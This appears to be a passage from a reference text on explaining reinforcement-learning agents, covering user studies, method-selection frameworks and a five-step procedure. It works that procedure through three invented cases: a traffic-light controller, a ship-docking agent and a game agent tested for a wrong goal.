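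This result helps interpret an earlier comparison of pictures with text. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) tested PolicyExplainer, the interface with fixed questions, on ten computer science graduate students. PolicyExplainer fits a decision tree to the agent's choices and draws the relevant conditions as coloured paths. The alternative was text from the same Hayes and Shah method. All ten students preferred the pictures, and several gave up trying to understand the text.

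Mishra and colleagues asked participants to work on each explanation until they thought they understood it and then rate it, but did not check whether they had understood correctly. The study therefore shows that participants preferred a carefully designed interface to long, automatically generated sentences. Filtering more than doubled the number of correct answers in the rescue study, so much of the problem probably lay in those particular sentences. The highway participants considered simplified text more useful than a diagram, so researchers can't assume that people generally prefer pictures.

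### Operators and clinicians

Most participants in these studies were students or paid online workers. They had learned the task minutes earlier and lost nothing if the agent failed. A dispatcher or a doctor knows the work far better, may have only seconds to decide, and could use the same explanation for months. These differences could make an explanation more or less helpful.

Experiments with such experts are scarce. Mishra and colleagues worked for several weeks with three researchers in HIV and vaccines, using an agent that recommends drugs for HIV patients. The agent reads six measurements, such as the number of infected cells, and chooses one of two drugs, both or neither. A specialist operated PolicyExplainer while the researchers decided what to investigate. The researchers found the tool easy to understand, and two of them said that its questions made them consider alternatives.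 One wanted confidence values instead of Q-values, and another asked whether the agent could adapt to a doctor's response. These comments are useful for designing an interface but don't show whether a doctor would notice a bad recommendation, which matters most in a clinic.

An explanation could even make an expert's decisions worse. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a study of neurologists which found that more explainable methods may disrupt their decision-making, and other work in which explanations led people to rely too much on a system. The review *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* describes explaining a policy to a decision maker as almost unexplored in those fields. More than half of the articles it covers did not test their policies empirically.

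Some findings are more likely than others to apply to professional users. In the goal, highway and rescue studies, which had different tasks and participants, people misjudged how much an explanation had helped them. Professionals may be better judges, but a company should not assume so, and high satisfaction among its dispatchers would be weak evidence that they understand the agent. Too much information is also likely to be a problem at work. The students who struggled with two explanations at once had eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than many operators have, although months of practice might partly make up for the shorter time.

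Rankings of particular formats are less likely to carry over. A decision tree may suit control engineers even better than it suited the highway participants, but suit clinicians without computing experience less well. Attribution scores may also be more useful to experts than tests on the public suggest. The NetEase engineers found their bug using knowledge that an online participant would not have had. Gyevnar and Towers accept small artificial tasks as a first step, but want researchers to move on to environments closer to real use.

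For an agent that gives recommendations, the most relevant test is whether its users accept good ones and reject bad ones. Suppose operators review 40 recorded recommendations, ten of them bad. Without an explanation, they reject six of the bad ones and six of the 30 good ones. With an explanation, they reject only three bad ones and one good one. They now make the right decision in 32 cases instead of 30, and would probably say the explanation helped. But they also accept seven bad recommendations instead of four, which in a hospital could outweigh the gain. A study should therefore report accepted bad recommendations and rejected good ones separately.

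## A selection procedure worked through on three tasks

A study with expert users can take weeks, so a team usually has time to test only one or two explanation methods this way and has to rule out the others beforehand. Several published procedures can help, although the most detailed ones were written for classifiers.

### Procedures for classifiers

AI Explainability 360 is IBM's open-source toolkit of explanation methods. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, arrange its methods in a small decision tree. Whoever is choosing a method answers four main questions:

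- Is one fixed explanation enough, or should users be able to ask follow-up questions?
- Does the data need explaining, or the model?
- Should the explanation cover one prediction or the whole model?
- Is the model itself readable, or does it need a post hoc explanation?

The last branches lead to a form of explanation, such as similar examples, important features or a surrogate. In the paper's example, a bank uses a model to recommend loan decisions. For a loan officer checking one approval, the branches lead to a method that finds similar applicants. A rejected applicant needs to know what to change, so the branches lead to a method based on features. For an executive who wants to know whether the model is generally reasonable, they lead to a surrogate.

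The tree is quick to use, but it puts LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations on the same branch, so it can't help an engineer choose among them. It also leaves out how soon the user needs the explanation and whether anyone needs a proof. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the toolkit had grown from eight methods to ten and had a web demonstration of the loan example.

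*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) covers more of the practical constraints. It describes each method on an "ID card", listing details such as the data the method accepts, how much computation it needs and its fidelity. A second card records what the user needs, based on a questionnaire. Its questions include how quickly the user wants an explanation, how large it can be, whether an approximation is acceptable, and whether a readable model is an option.

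Someone then has to match the two cards. Vermeire and colleagues found no general rule for this, because one need can depend on several properties of a method. Whether an explanation is too complex, for example, depends on its size, its format and the features it uses. They recommend analysing each case separately and recording the reasons for the choice and its risks. When they published the cards, they were still interviewing users and had not yet tested whether the matching works.

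Other work helps with only part of the choice. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) combines more than 50 surveys into one list of method properties but does not analyze the user's situation. Němeček, Peleška and colleagues start from the European Union's AI Act, which gives users of high-risk applications a right to an explanation. Their framework uses six requirements to connect high-risk areas with the roles of the people who receive explanations.

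### What these procedures leave out for agents

The ID card of Vermeire and colleagues has an entry for reinforcement learning, and their questions for users cover both single decisions and the whole model. But none of them covers what a decision will lead to. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that feature scores leave this out too. Users may also need to know why the agent changed its plan, and the agent's designers have to decide when to offer an explanation. Baier and colleagues say the field still needs a single taxonomy covering planning, reinforcement learning and robotics.

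The review *Reinforcement Learning Interpretation Methods* (Alharin, Doan and Sartipi, 2020) compares methods by type, scope, format, fidelity and when in training they apply. It says that fidelity matters most for post hoc explanations and performance matters most for readable policies, but it doesn't turn its criteria into a sequence of steps.

*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies and sorts methods by the user questions they can answer. It also records whether an explanation covers later consequences. Explanations from readable policies don't, because these policies choose an action from the current state alone. The review separates methods that require changing the agent before training from those that work on an agent already trained, which matters to a team that can't retrain its agent.

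Dorsch and Moll (2025) distinguish explanations that state the reasons from those that give visual or textual cues from which users must infer the reasons. A video clip gives only cues, so a team that uses clips should check what viewers infer from them.

### Five steps

The following procedure is original to this reference. It combines these proposals with the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

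1. Write down the user's question, the alternative the user has in mind, and what the user will do with the answer. Remove methods that answer a different question.
2. Remove methods that fail a hard constraint. The usual ones are the form of the input, the time available, the need for a proof, and whether the team can retrain the agent.
3. Try a readable policy and measure how much reward it loses. Decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable.
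4. Test the fidelity of any post hoc explanation by intervention: change something it marks as important and compare the agent's response with what the explanation predicts.
5. Test the remaining method on its intended users, doing the task they need it for.

The procedure starts with the quickest steps. The first may take one meeting and the second an afternoon, while the last can take weeks. Setting the limits before measuring prevents a team from lowering them to suit a method it already likes.

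The intervention in step 4 can take several forms. Saulières describes a test by Wäldchen and colleagues in which an agent plays the board game Connect4 but sees only the squares that an explanation method marks as important. If the agent still wins, those squares are enough to play well.

The three tasks below are invented, as are all their measurements.

### A junction controller with 12 sensor readings

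A network controls the traffic lights at a junction using 12 inputs, which are the queue length and longest wait in each of five lanes, the time since the lights last changed, and the longest pedestrian wait. Trained operators handle complaints and can override the lights. The city requires proof that the network always chooses the pedestrian phase once someone has waited 90 seconds.

The operators want to know why one lane got a green light instead of another. Step 1 rules out a policy summary, because it shows typical behaviour and doesn't explain individual choices.

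Step 2 rules out saliency maps because the 12 readings aren't laid out in space. Time limits don't rule out any method, because operators study complaints after the event. The proof requirement is stricter, because SHAP and LIME scores can't prove that the network will always respond to a waiting pedestrian, and a proof about a surrogate tree wouldn't apply to the network. The engineer could try to verify the network, but adding a fixed rule that overrides it after 90 seconds is simpler. The engineer can therefore either keep the network, with this rule and a post hoc explanation, or use a decision tree with the same rule as its first test.

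For step 3, the city accepts an increase of up to 5% in average delay per car. The engineer distils the network into trees of three sizes and simulates the same 50 days of traffic with each controller.

| Controller, with the pedestrian rule | Average delay per car | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 40.0 seconds | – |
| Tree with 32 leaves | 40.6 seconds | 1.5% |
| Tree with 16 leaves | 41.2 seconds | 3% |
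| Tree with 8 leaves | 45.6 seconds | 14% |

The tree with 16 leaves is the smallest one within the 2-second limit on added delay. Its delay is 1.2 seconds longer than the network's on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. The standard error is 1.4/√50, or about 0.2 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, which is entirely below the limit. The engineer should also check each lane separately, because the average increase can be small even when the delay on a quiet side road is long.

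Another way to set the size of the tree is Conservative Q-Improvement, which Alharin and colleagues describe. This method adds a branch only if the branch improves the expected reward by more than a chosen threshold.

At step 4, the tree doesn't need to match the network, because the tree now controls the lights. The engineer only has to check that the diagram on the operators' screen matches the running program. Changing a queue reading from just below a threshold to just above it should switch the lights as the diagram shows. If it doesn't, the program may be measuring queues in metres while the diagram gives them in cars.

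For step 5, operators judge 20 recorded choices, five of which were bad because a sensor had stuck. Half of the operators see the path through the tree, and the other half see only the readings. The tree is useful if the first group rejects more of the bad choices without rejecting many more of the good ones. Operators who want to know whether a queue will clear in the next five minutes need a simulation, since the tree contains no forecast.

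If no tree small enough to read stayed within the 5% limit, the city should keep the network with its pedestrian rule and explain individual choices afterwards. If the reward has separate parts for cars and pedestrians, and the team can retrain the network, reward decomposition would show more directly than SHAP scores why the network did not choose a particular lane. A failed test with operators would be a reason to redesign the display first, because the tree would still be safe and easy to check.

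### A docking ship with a tenth of a second

A network docks a ship. Ten times a second, it reads nine numbers, such as the distance to the berth and the forward speed, and sets five thruster commands. An officer on the bridge can take over. The shipping company wants an explanation ready before the next command, which leaves 0.1 seconds to produce it.

The officer wants to know why the ship is behaving as it is and whether to take over. Scores for the readings can explain the ship's behavior, but the decision to take over depends on what happens next, so the officer also needs a forecast of the ship's path.

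At step 2, the time limit rules out some methods but not all numerical ones. One run of the network takes 0.1 milliseconds on the ship's computer, or 0.02 milliseconds per run when the computer processes many together. The table shows what each method would need.

| Method | Work for one explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, all combinations | 2⁹ = 512 sets of known readings × 50 recorded states = 25,600 runs | 512 milliseconds |
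| LIME | 5,000 altered states, then fitting a formula | Over 100 milliseconds |
| KernelSHAP, 64 sampled sets | 64 × 50 = 3,200 runs | 64 milliseconds |
| DeepSHAP | 250 passes back through the network at 0.04 milliseconds each | 10 milliseconds |
| Linear model tree with 100 leaves | A few comparisons and five short formulas | Under 1 millisecond |

LIME and the full version of KernelSHAP drop out. The sampled version of KernelSHAP fits the time limit on its own, but its scores depend on which sets it samples, so the most important reading could change between two explanations of the same state. It also leaves only 36 milliseconds for the forecast, which needs 40. Simulating the next 20 seconds takes 200 steps of 0.2 milliseconds, each with one run of the network and one of a ship model. The sampled version therefore drops out as well.

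These times should come from the slowest runs, not the average. The ship makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so if 1% of explanations were late, the officer would get 360 late ones an hour.

At step 3, the team tests the linear model tree as the controller. The company accepts at most 15 failures in 1,000 simulated dockings. The network fails in 10 and the tree in 69, so the team keeps the network as the controller and can use the tree only as a surrogate, with DeepSHAP as the alternative explanation method.

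The surrogate must now pass step 4. The team moves the simulated ship or changes its speed, then recalculates all nine readings. Changing one reading alone could produce an impossible combination, because moving a ship changes its distance from both the berth and the nearest obstacle. The team then compares the change in the network's command with the change the tree's formula predicts. A prediction passes if it has the right direction and is within 25% of the true size. The team wants 90% of predictions to pass, both in open water and near the quay.

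In open water, 460 of 500 predictions (92%) pass. Within 20 metres of the quay, only 355 of 500 (71%) do. An overall figure of 81.5% would not have shown how poor the explanations are near the quay, where a mistake is most likely to cause damage. The team trains a new tree with more examples from near the quay and tests it on new states, where 455 of 500 predictions (91%) pass.

During docking, the software can also compare the tree's commands with the network's and hide the displayed scores if they differ by more than 5% of a command's range. This check takes almost no computation, but it can't detect a tree that matches the network's commands for the wrong reason, so the intervention test is still necessary.

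For step 5, officers supervise simulated dockings, and the distance sensor fails in some of them. One group sees only the predicted path, and another also sees the scores. The team measures how often officers take over when they should, how often they do so needlessly, and how long they take. If the scores slow officers down without improving their decisions, the team should show only the path.

A longer time limit could also change the choice. No officer can read ten explanations a second. If the company accepts one per second, the full KernelSHAP calculation fits within the limit, although its scores will describe a command that is half a second old. The team could then run the same intervention test on KernelSHAP and the tree and choose the more faithful one. If both failed near the quay, the officer should see only the predicted path there.

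### A game agent that may have the wrong goal

An agent plays a mining game from screen images. Its developer wanted it to rescue trapped miners, but suspects that it is collecting gold, which often lies near them. The developer wants to know whether the agent is trying to reach the miners or the gold, and will retrain it if it is the gold. There is no time limit, and nobody needs a proof.

| Method | Drops out at | Reason |
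|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Step 1 | It marks what affects an action but doesn't identify the goal |
| SHAP scores for single pixels | Step 2 | A single pixel has no meaning for the developer |
| Decision tree on pixels | Step 2 | Its tests would compare the brightness of single pixels |
| Reward decomposition | Step 2 | It requires retraining, which could produce an agent with a different goal |
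| Decision tree on object positions | Step 3 | It scores 310 points, against the network's 820 |

The tree in the last row uses the positions of miners and gold, which the developer can read from the game's memory. Even a high score wouldn't have shown that the tree pursues the same goal as the network. The tree would be a good choice only if the developer were willing to replace the network with it.

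The remaining option is to use recorded behaviour. A standard policy summary may not help, because a clip of the agent walking towards a miner with gold beside him is consistent with both goals. The developer needs scenes in which the goals conflict.

A heat map can still suggest what to test. According to Alharin and colleagues, Atrey and colleagues write claims about heat maps in a fixed form: something is bright, so the agent has learned to recognise it, which leads to a certain behaviour. Here, the claim would be that the gold is bright, so the agent has learned to recognise it and will walk towards it. The developer can test the last part, the behaviour.

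For step 4, the developer builds 40 levels with a miner on one side and gold on the other, at equal distances, and chooses the sides at random. The game draws these levels normally, so the agent sees realistic images. It goes to the gold first in 34 levels. If it had no preference, the probability of 34 or more would be about 4 in a million. The developer then removes the gold from another 40 levels, and the agent reaches the miner in only 12. Together, these results are strong evidence that the agent has learned to collect gold rather than to rescue miners.

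The developer now has an answer from the experiment and doesn't need step 5. If the agent had gone to the miner first in 34 levels, the suspicion would have been wrong, and the developer would have needed to look for another cause of the odd behaviour. A result near 20 would have suggested that the agent has no clear preference or pursues something else, such as the nearest exit.

Step 5 matters if the studio wants its testers to spot wrong goals in future agents by watching clips. To find out whether they can, the developer trains four agents with different goals: miners, gold, exits and avoiding enemies. Each tester watches clips of one agent, chosen at random, and picks its goal from the four. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. The developer chooses the agent at random because testers may tend to answer "gold" whatever they see, which would make them look accurate if every clip showed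 the gold collector.

### How many answers are enough?

The developer considers the clips useful if testers answer correctly about 50% of the time, close to the 53% that people reached with videos in the Ms. Pac-Man study. The number of testers should give the clips at most a 5% chance of passing the test if everyone is guessing, and at least an 80% chance if the true accuracy is 50%.

With *n* independent answers and a true accuracy of *p*, the probability of at least *c* correct answers is

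$$P(X \ge c) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The smallest number that meets both conditions is 26 answers, with a pass mark of 11 correct. The formula gives a 4.0% chance of passing by guessing (*p* = 0.25) and an 83.7% chance of passing if the clips produce the hoped-for accuracy (*p* = 0.5).

| Answers | Pass mark | Chance of passing by guessing | Chance of passing at 50% accuracy |
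|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 4.1% | 74.8% |
| 23 | 10 | 4.1% | 79.8% |
| **26** | **11** | **4.0%** | **83.7%** |
| 27 | 12 | 2.2% | 77.9% |
| 33 | 13 | 4.8% | 91.9% |

Adding one more answer can make the test less likely to detect useful clips. With 27 answers, guessing would reach a pass mark of 11 5.3% of the time, so the mark has to rise to 12, and clips that lead to 50% accuracy are less likely to reach it. A developer who wants a 90% chance of detecting useful clips needs 33 answers.

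The developer needs 26 testers who each give one answer, because the answers must be independent. If five testers gave five or six answers each, one who misunderstood the game might get all of theirs wrong. If fewer than 11 of the 26 testers are right, the studio shouldn't rely on clips to find wrong goals and should build test levels for each new agent instead.

Passing the test would show only that the clips are better than guessing. To compare them with another explanation that leads to 35% accuracy, the studio would need about 130 testers in each group, using the usual approximation for comparing two proportions with the same 5% significance level and 80% power. For a small studio, building 40 test levels may well be cheaper.
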